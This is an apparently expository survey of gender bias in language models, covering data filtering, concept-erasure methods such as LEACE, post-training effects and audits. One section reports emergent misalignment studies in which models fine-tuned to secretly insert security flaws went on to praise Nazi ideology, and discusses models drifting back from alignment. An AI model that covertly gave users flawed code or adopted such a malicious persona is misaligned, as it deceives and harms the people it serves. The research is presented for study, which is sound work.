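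Filtering works better for dangerous knowledge than for hatred. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons produced models that were hard to teach that knowledge later. It suggests that filtering is less effective against abuse because being abusive doesn't require exact information, as making a weapon does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a model trained on filtered text will still have seen the words in toxic sentences, but in harmless contexts. It can therefore combine them into insults.

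None of these experiments measured gender stereotypes. The sentence "The engineer said that he would be late" isn't toxic, so a toxicity filter would leave an 80/20 split in pronouns unchanged. It would probably also keep a courteous magazine article arguing that women should give up engineering when they marry. Li and colleagues' results concern offensive language, and a model can express the article's position without using any.

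The method from *Alignment Pretraining* might transfer more easily to views of this kind, because it adds examples of the desired behaviour and doesn't need to detect the bad ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies it to compassion for animals, and compares documents such as institutional reports with question-and-answer pairs on the same subject. A version for gender could add articles about women who are engineers. The articles should probably show them at work rather than deny the stereotype. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* notes that models can learn imperfectly from documents that contain negations, and articles stating that engineers are not all men would also repeatedly put the words "engineers" and "men" close together.

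## Gender inside the model, and attempts to erase it

Changing a corpus only helps if the developer then trains a model on it. A developer who already has a trained model can try editing its internal vectors instead. If gender is encoded in an identifiable part of those vectors, deleting that part should stop the model from using gender.

### The gender direction

The difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" mostly reflects gender, and the differences between "man" and "woman" or "son" and "daughter" point roughly the same way. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten such differences into one gender direction, $g$, a vector of length one. For a word with vector $w$, the inner product $w \cdot g$ measures how far the word leans towards "he" (positive) or "she" (negative). Subtracting that part removes the lean:

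$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

Bolukbasi and colleagues left words such as "mother" alone, because they are gendered by definition, and applied the formula to words such as "nurse".

In an invented example with two dimensions, the vector for "he" is (1, 0) and the vector for "she" is (−1, 0), so the first dimension is the gender direction. The second number is positive for words that occur in text about looking after people and negative for words that occur in text about machines.

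| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| engineer | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| mechanic | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

After the edit, no occupation is closer to "he" than to "she". But "nurse" is 0.2 away from "receptionist" and 1.6 away from "engineer", so a program that sorts the four words into two clusters will separate the stereotypically female jobs from the stereotypically male ones.

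Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this happens in real word vectors. They tested Bolukbasi's method and a 2018 method by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, which trains vectors to concentrate gender information in one number and then drops that number. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, excluding those gendered by definition, and used a program to sort them into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 such words to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Chance would give 50% on both tests.

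| Test | Bolukbasi's method, before → after | Zhao's method, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses the original lean | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They worried that a program screening CVs could learn to prefer words from the male cluster even if it ignored "he" and "she".

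Some of this clustering, though, comes from what the words mean. In the example above, "engineer" belongs near "mechanic" because both jobs involve machines, whoever does them. The figures show that a program can recover the old gender groups, but not how much of the grouping a developer should want to remove.

These results are about word vectors, and modern assistants are far more advanced. The argument still applies to any method that deletes one direction chosen in advance, because a model, like text, contains the same information about gender in more than one place.

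### Removing one direction after another

An obvious response is to keep going until no gender is left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, did this with a method called iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to predict gender.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier uses, so that its score is the same for every vector.
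3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten learned directions from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could identify a word's gender lean 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after they removed ten directions based on pairs such as "he" and "she".

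After 35 rounds, the accuracy of linear classifiers had fallen to 49.3%, and the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found no longer matched gender. But a small neural network, which isn't limited to adding up weighted numbers, still recovered the lean 85.0% of the time. Occupations also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original lean and the lean of the words around it fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

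Repeated rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the average male and average female vectors, blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did and disturbed other relationships between words less.

### The LEACE condition

Averages work so well because they are all that matters to a linear classifier. *LEACE* (2023), whose title is short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about gender from a set of vectors exactly when the average vector is the same for every gender. If $X$ is the vector and $Z$ is the gender label, the condition is

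$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[X] \text{ for every } z \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = 0$$

The right-hand side means that no number in the vector covaries with gender. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. So if men and women have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives them the same average score, and training one with a standard loss function does no better than ignoring the vector.

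Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

$W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that covaries with gender, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that if the vectors already vary equally in every direction and have a mean of zero, LEACE reduces to simple projection.

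In the example with four occupations, the stereotypically female jobs average (−0.7, 0.7) and the male ones average (0.7, −0.7). LEACE removes the direction between these averages rather than the one between "he" and "she". This breaks up the clusters, but "nurse" and "mechanic" both end up at (0.1, 0.1), so the model can no longer distinguish them. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, so they usually lose much less information.

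The condition doesn't stop non-linear classifiers from identifying gender. Suppose half the women in a dataset have the value −1, the other half have 1, and all the men have 0. Both groups average zero, but a program that checks whether the value is zero can identify everyone's gender.

Both methods were given the same practical test, using BERT's vectors for the online biographies described earlier. The gap in this table is the typical difference, within a job, between the share of women and the share of men whose job a classifier identifies correctly.

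| Method | Accuracy on professions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

LEACE reduced accuracy less, but most of the gap returned when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors. This is a serious problem in practice because developers who edit vectors will often train a model on them afterwards.

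### Why the gap can come back

LEACE makes the averages equal for all women and all men, but not for female and male nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a linear edit can't generally do both. Take any linear score that is higher on average for nurses than for other people. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of women and men who are nurses, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores of nurses and of everyone else. If women and men in the same job have the same average score, the difference between the averages for all women and all men is

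$$(p_1 - p_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

If 30% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses, and the score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for others, women average 0.30 and men 0.05. LEACE makes these two averages equal, so the edited vectors must either stop separating nurses from other people or give women and men in the same job different scores. The second possibility may explain why the gap came back.

He and colleagues tested their method on face photographs and chest X-rays rather than text, but the proof applies to any vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem and trained each of their gender classifiers on people from a single profession. That may be why null-space projection kept the gap small, though it reduced accuracy more.

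### Non-linear erasure and later layers

Non-linear methods can hide gender from stronger classifiers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained a network to turn each vector into a new one, so that a second network could rebuild the original from the new vector and the person's gender. A penalty discouraged the new vector from containing any information about gender. The new vector should therefore keep everything from the original except gender.

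After the new method was applied to BERT's vectors for the biographies, non-linear classifiers could identify gender only about 56% of the time, close to chance, but could still identify profession about 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, at the same level of erasure, they identified profession about 61% of the time. When the new method was applied to vectors from a small Llama 3.2 model, the figures were about 63% for gender and 81% for profession.

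The theory behind this method assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, and it is clearly false for biographies. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a different method with a similar trade-off. The fewer dimensions it kept, the harder it was to recover gender from word vectors. The LEACE researchers suspect that blocking every non-linear classifier without doing damage requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

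Large models create another difficulty because they process text in many layers. If a developer erases gender from one layer, later layers may rebuild it from non-linear traces or from other words in the passage. *LEACE* proposes editing every layer in order from the first, fitting each edit to the output of the layers already edited. It tests this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, but not on gender. Erasing parts of speech from Pythia 6.9B raised the average loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, which is worse than predicting words from their overall frequency alone. Removing random directions raised it only to 0.66. The model clearly relied on parts of speech, so a developer could not remove them without ruining it.

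### Editing a model that screens job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried only to keep race and gender from affecting models' decisions about whom to interview, not to remove everything the models had learned about either.

In one study, models assessed real résumés with changed names. Instructions to avoid bias worked in a simple version of the task. But when the task included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with smaller effects for gender than for race.

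To edit four open models, they found the difference between the average internal activity for each pair of groups, using a separate set of artificial examples. This gave a direction $u$ for gender and another for race. They then moved every vector $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions on each direction, at every layer and every token:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Moving values to the midpoint rather than to zero matters. Suppose men average 10 on the gender direction and women average 8. Moving everyone to 9 is a small change, but simple projection moves everyone to 0, which puts the model in a state it has probably never been in. Simple projection severely damaged the Gemma 3 models in early trials.

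The edit reduced the differences to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the researchers had derived the directions from other signals. The table shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
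| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that editing a model's internals can work. The edit succeeded partly because the task was narrow. Whether to interview someone should rarely depend on gender, so the model could lose that information and still do the task well. Karvonen and Marks note that an edited model might still associate nurses with stereotypes about caregiving. The same edit might do more harm in an assistant that has to translate "she" or answer questions about pregnancy.

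### Steering and single features

Steering, which Li and colleagues used against toxicity, can have confusing results with gender. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) tested it on search models that scored male and female versions of 100 documents differently. Steering the word vectors in either direction narrowed the difference, so it may have worked just by adding noise. Later components that carried gender information also helped match search terms to documents, and steering those could make the search results worse.

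A developer could also switch off individual features found with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into many parts. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried this with hundreds of features linked to stereotypes about gender, age, disability and other categories. The gender features included ones for pronouns, words such as "women", and family roles.

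The results depended heavily on the autoencoder. Of two sets of features for Llama 3.1, switching off a feature reduced measured bias 62.5% of the time in one but only 43.4% of the time in the other, where the average effect was almost zero. No feature had a stable effect across all the social categories. A feature's label is therefore a poor predictor of what removing the feature will do.

### Information that a model may not use

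Much of this research is open to the objection that finding gender inside a model is not evidence of bias. Any competent model must distinguish "he" from "she", and a classifier may be able to detect gender in a model's activity even if the model doesn't use that information.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that in three models, stereotypes were easiest for classifiers to detect in the middle layers, but the activity that most influenced the answer was in the last layer, 36% to 53% of the model's depth away. This supports the objection, though less strongly than it seems to. The last layer naturally has a large influence because the answer comes directly from it. The classifiers also compared a correct answer with a stereotyped answer that contradicted the passage, so they may have detected the contradiction rather than the stereotype.

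To answer the objection, researchers can change the information and see whether the output changes, as Yahia and colleagues did with activation patching. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained a classifier to detect features of language associated with women, such as hedging, in a small Llama 3.2 model. Steering the model along the classifier's direction made it hedge more, so the model does use something close to what the classifier detects.

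Internal tests are most useful if they can find a bias that behavioural tests miss. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one in how three open models represent a user's expertise. They averaged each model's activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted its average on sentences by beginners to get an expertise direction. Adding this direction made the models' answers harder to read, as one would expect for an expert audience, but it also affected hiring decisions. Gemma 2 2B normally accepted 49.6% of candidates, compared with 74.6% when the direction was added and 24.8% when it was subtracted.

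Fuentes and Mueller then asked 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, adding remarks such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The internal expertise score varied more between groups of users than the reading level of the answers did. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate bias.

Their evidence is weaker for gender than for some other characteristics. The text describes internal differences by gender and race, but the caption to the main results reports no significant ones. Differences by income were clearer, but they also appeared in the reading level, so a behavioural test would have caught them. In the hiring task, Llama 3 often had higher expertise scores for candidates it rejected, so it is doubtful that the direction measures the same thing in every setting.

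The steering experiments show that pushing a model along the expertise direction changes what it does, but the shift caused by the word "woman" may be far smaller. A better test would be to steer the model by exactly that amount, without mentioning gender, and check whether its advice changes.

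## What post-training changes and what it leaves in place

Every assistant goes through post-training, whether or not its developer also edits the training corpus or the model's vectors. The base model already has associations and stances before post-training begins, and comparing checkpoints from before and after shows which of them post-training replaces.

### Stances follow the example answers

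Bhatia and colleagues applied their measure of stances, described in the first section, to base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on one of two popular sets of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. The developers of both sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to express opinions.

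The opinions the models expressed changed during training, and the change depended on the dataset. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

These shifts match the training data. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the examples that touched on their 11 topics, and it labelled 72.3% of those in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive. WildChat has over five times as many examples as Alpaca, which may be why it had the larger effect, but size can't explain why the shifts went in different directions.

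In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model trained on them may learn to avoid the subject of immigration rather than discuss both sides of it.

### When preference training moves a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models preference training on two standard datasets. The models' stances mostly stayed close to where fine-tuning had left them, though the paper's word "minimal" slightly understates the change. One method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had moved the stance on immigration.

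The shifts are probably small because the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers about immigration are neutral, a preference for one of them teaches the model nothing about immigration.

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a value and one that opposed it. The supporting answer was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset and always the rejected one in the other. They compared three training methods: PPO, the older method, which uses a separate reward model; direct preference optimisation (DPO); and SimPO, a variant of DPO that stops increasing the chosen answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. The table shows how far each method moved the small Llama model towards the chosen side after fine-tuning on WildChat.

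| Topic and chosen side | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.53 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.46 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, support | +0.04 | +0.33 | +0.42 |
| Gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, oppose | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.61 |

When the preferred and rejected answers differed clearly, DPO moved stances by about half the scale, even toward opposing gender equality, while PPO hardly moved them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty did allow larger shifts.

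The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO had a large effect on the model trained on Alpaca. When the chosen answers opposed gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights, that model's support for them fell by 0.53. (The paper prints identical changes for a Qwen model, so one of the two sets of figures is probably a mistake.) PPO trains a model only on answers the model writes itself. After training on WildChat, the model may have written too few answers against gender equality for the reward model to reinforce. DPO avoids this problem because its training pairs supply the answers.

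### More women, but in the same jobs

Stated opinions are only part of what a model expresses. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed gender associations through post-training. They used four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: the base model and one from each of the three stages of post-training. The checkpoints wrote 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the worker's gender for half of the stories and left it to the model for the rest. A second language model labeled the gender of each main character, and its labels matched the prompt in 90.5% of the stories where the prompt had given a gender.

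When the model had to choose, each later checkpoint was more likely than the base model to write about a woman:

| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The intervals overlap a lot. Fine-tuning clearly made a difference, but it is much less clear that the two later stages added to it.

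An odds ratio of 3.14 can mean a large or small change in percentage points. Suppose the base model writes a programmer as a woman in 20% of stories, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 3.14 gives about 0.79, or 44% of stories. If it writes a carpenter as a woman in 1% of stories, the same multiplication raises that to only 3%.

The differences between jobs were far larger than the effect of training. The odds that a secretary was a woman were over a thousand times the odds for a carpenter. That comparison pools all four checkpoints, so it can't show whether the differences narrowed a little during training. But Gadhia and colleagues report that the male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to go to women.

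Post-training made Olmo 3 worse when judged against US labour statistics. It wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap grew at every stage. The base model already did this for nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked. The older OLMo-7B, by contrast, wrote about women even less often than its corpus did. One possible reason is that Olmo 3's midtraining already includes text that resembles an assistant's.

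When the gender was stated, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. After post-training, the stories about women were about half a standard deviation less varied than those about men, because the ones about men had become much more varied and the ones about women had barely changed. This difference did not appear when the model chose the gender itself.

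### Where the extra women might come from

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data. It contained 7.7% more female words than male ones (2.41 million versus 2.24 million), a difference far too small to double the odds of a female character. Mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male, which would lead us to expect a shift toward male characters instead.

Part of the shift may come from the prompts. The base model received the opening of a story to continue, while the later checkpoints received an instruction to write one. Both prompts also asked the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity". A model trained to follow instructions may treat those words as a cue to choose a character from an under-represented group.

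Gadhia and colleagues may also have searched the wrong text. They classified users' messages to find out which gender went with each occupation, but fine-tuning teaches a model to write the answers. Their count of gendered words mixes stories with the rest of the data. A few thousand stories about invented women would hardly affect a total of 4.65 million words, yet they would be the examples most like the test. Counting the main characters of each gender in the stories would be a better check.

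The data might also carry a preference that no word count could detect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes training a model on number sequences written by a misaligned model. The new model could become misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. That experiment didn't involve gender, so this is only a guess about Olmo 3. The prompts and the unexamined answers seem more likely explanations.

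### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Female characters became more common in Olmo 3's output during post-training, but their jobs followed a pattern already in the base model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a method called cross-tuning to separate the influence of pretraining and post-training. The study used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. The researchers trained each model on each set three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models.

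Researchers measured 32 biases in language models, most of them cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question affects the answer. If fine-tuning creates the biases, models fine-tuned on the same example answers should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining creates them, the similar models should be those built from the same pretrained model.

The base model mattered more than the example answers. Models with the same base were on average about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, while models with the same example answers were about 4% closer than models with different ones. On a measure of grouping where 0 means none and 1 means perfect, sorting by base scored 0.104 and sorting by example answers scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining is true only in comparison with the example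 answers.

The results for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, suggest that fine-tuning brought the bias out but the base model largely determined its direction. On valid arguments, neither base model showed much of it (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5, on a scale from −1 to 1). The standard fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the example answers, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones.

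OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in their corpora, so some of the effect attributed to pretraining may not come from the text. The fine-tuning method also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which could have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. The second concern is less serious because Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had trained all the parameters.

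### Why stances move more than associations

Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly changes a model's responses about immigration. Yahia and colleagues found that post-training hardly changes stereotype scores or the internal states behind them. These findings don't contradict each other because they concern different things.

A developer can change many of a model's stances by teaching it a single habit. A model that learns to reply "people disagree about this" will get a neutral score on immigration, abortion and the death penalty, even if none of its associations with immigrants has changed. Learning to decline a question has little effect on a stereotype score, which depends on whether the model assigns a higher probability to a word such as "soft" than to "determined" in a sentence about girls.

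The stories fall somewhere between the two. After post-training, the model wrote about women more often, a general habit that can apply to every job at once. The ranking of jobs, which depends on many separate associations, stayed largely the same. Thaler and colleagues found much the same pattern in the older OLMo.

The training data is another part of the explanation. Ordinary example answers include many replies to questions of opinion, but probably few sentences that contradict a stereotype about carpenters. Post-training can change associations when the data targets them, as in Derner and colleagues' experiment with stories about women. None of these studies measured stances and associations in the same checkpoints, which would be the most direct way to compare them.

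### Drifting back towards pretraining

If post-training leaves much of the base model in place, further training might bring the old behaviour back. Ji and colleagues call this tendency to revert "elasticity" and explain it in terms of data compression.

A model that predicts text can also compress it, because likely words need fewer bits. This is the same quantity as the training loss, so a model that fits a dataset well also compresses it well. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a small one $D_2$ (alignment) and an even smaller one $D_3$ that arrives later. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, and $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$, their theorem states that

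$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, training on new text worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the corpus. Ji and colleagues compare the corpus to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak one, joined end to end. The weak spring stretches much further when the pair is pulled.

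The proof assumes, for simplicity, that every token is a 0 or a 1, that a larger model captures longer sequences perfectly, and that the frequencies of the possible answers follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider the last assumption the theory's main weakness. The assumption that the model trains on all three datasets together is more worrying, because real training happens in sequence and the most recent text can have a large influence, as it did when the Pythia researchers changed pronouns near the end of pretraining. The theorem also shows only that the model gets worse at the alignment data, which could happen without the model returning to its earlier behaviour.

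Ji and colleagues tested the idea more directly in several experiments. In one, they saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.2320 against 0.2327). This could mean that models resist alignment, or that the earlier checkpoints produced more predictable answers, which would be easier for any model to learn.

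In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more good training started out better, but they got worse faster and levelled off at a lower point. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this theory, attributes the pattern to a restoring force that pulls a model back towards its pretrained state and grows with the distance from it.

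That result is surprising because one might expect more good training to protect a model. But the second round of training explicitly taught the bad behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether the model returned to old behaviour or learned new behaviour. None of these tests measured gender stereotypes.

Other experiments suggest a weaker pull back towards the base model. Bhatia and colleagues' models kept most of their new stances through a further round of ordinary preference training. Webster and colleagues' edited BERT regained only part of its skew in later training, and the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* still had an effect after post-training. Earlier behaviour can return, but how much returns depends on what the model learns in later training.

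### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can bring out repugnant views even when the new training data contains none. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including praise for Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. This is the emergent misalignment discussed earlier in connection with role-playing.

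Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters. An assistant that secretly gives people flawed code resembles a malicious character, and a model that learns to write as that character may also express its other views.

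If so, those views should already be in the base model. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model without post-training, so it doesn't depend on how a developer trains an assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's internal activity before the narrow training can partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards, and so can activity from the pretrained model.

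In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for characters among the features that had become more active, and found features for sarcasm, manipulation and requests to behave as an unrestricted AI. Strengthening a single feature could make a model misaligned even without the harmful fine-tuning. The most effective feature in Gemma 2 was labelled "prescriptive gender morality". Strengthening it produced misaligned answers 35% of the time, compared with at most 27.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

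They then ran a million web pages through the models to see which pages activated these features. Stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion writing came up repeatedly. These pages show what kind of text the features respond to, but not where the models learned them, since the developers haven't released the models' training data.

Training on the pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. In one test, at most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised the rate to over 10%, with few incoherent answers, so the question-and-answer format or GPT-4o-mini's phrasing must contribute. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role instead of creating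 a new one.

Researchers still disagree about whether post-training selects a persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that this idea doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different account, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its personas apart. To test this, it proposes repeating the harmful training while preserving the model's answers in other roles. If the assistant still became malicious, a switch of persona would be enough to explain the change.

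Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak causal tests have led researchers across the field to read too much into models' behaviour. The standard test for emergent misalignment gives this complaint some support. It has only eight questions, and in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues a language model scored the answers against fixed cut-offs. Different questions or a different judge could change the size of the effect, though the large gap between models given the harmful training and the controls is harder to dismiss.

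The effect is also easier to reverse than its name suggests. After harmful medical training, 22.9% of Llama 3.1's answers were misaligned. Strengthening a single feature linked to the model's claims to be an assistant cut that to 1.7%. The helpful assistant persona had remained in the model through the harmful training, much as the villain personas had remained through the training that made the model an assistant.

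## Audits of finished models

Most people use only the finished model, through an app whose developer publishes neither the training corpus nor the checkpoints. Outside researchers can still audit the model by sending it many prompts that differ in one detail, such as the name on a CV, and comparing the answers.

### Direct and indirect tests

In a direct test, the auditor asks the model for its opinion, as in "Are men better engineers than women?" Most assistants now say no or refuse to answer. In an indirect test, the auditor gives the model some other task and looks for a pattern of bias in the results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, sorts indirect tests by whether they examine word associations, generated text or decisions.

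Word-association tests adapt the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words. With a language model, researchers look at the pairs themselves. They might give it seven words about careers, such as "salary", and seven about home, such as "wedding", and have it write "Ben" or "Julia" after each. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, score the answers like this:

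$$\text{bias} = \frac{B_{\text{career}}}{B_{\text{career}}+B_{\text{home}}} + \frac{J_{\text{home}}}{J_{\text{career}}+J_{\text{home}}} - 1$$

Here $B_{\text{career}}$ is the number of career words the model assigns to Ben, $J_{\text{home}}$ is the number of home words it assigns to Julia, and the other terms are defined the same way. If Ben gets six career words and two home words, and Julia gets five home words and one career word, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. A model whose assignments are unrelated to the stereotype scores around 0, and one whose assignments always match it scores 1.

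Direct tests mostly measure a model's stances, and indirect tests mostly measure its associations, so the results can conflict.

### Models that pass direct tests and fail indirect ones

Bai and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) gave both kinds of test to assistants such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), models such as GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard direct benchmarks and mostly refused to agree with stereotyped statements. But their word associations were significantly biased in every category, most strongly for race and then for gender.

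Bai and colleagues also had the models make decisions. The best test of bias was a relative decision, which compares two people, such as deciding which of two managers should run a workshop on family life and which should run one on business. Questions about one person at a time revealed less. A comparison is more sensitive because a model that only slightly prefers one person can choose that person every time. This also means that a comparison can make a slight preference look like a strong one.

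The word associations predicted these decisions better than a measure based on word vectors did. However, the researchers tested this by putting both tasks in one prompt, so a model's word pairs were in its context when it made the decision, and it may just have matched the decision to them.

It is also unclear how much a word-association score matters. If a test gives a model only the names Ben and Julia, the model has little except the stereotype to base its answer on. A high score shows that the model has learned the association, which it also needs to recognise sexism, but it doesn't show that the model would treat Julia unfairly in a real task.

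In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used dialect as an indirect clue to race. They compared how models judged speakers of standard American English and speakers of African American English, which has features such as the "be" in "she be working late". According to Haq and Saldías, the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when only their dialect suggested it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback. Those models are now several generations old, but the study was early evidence that such training could change what a model says about a group without changing how it judges the group's members.

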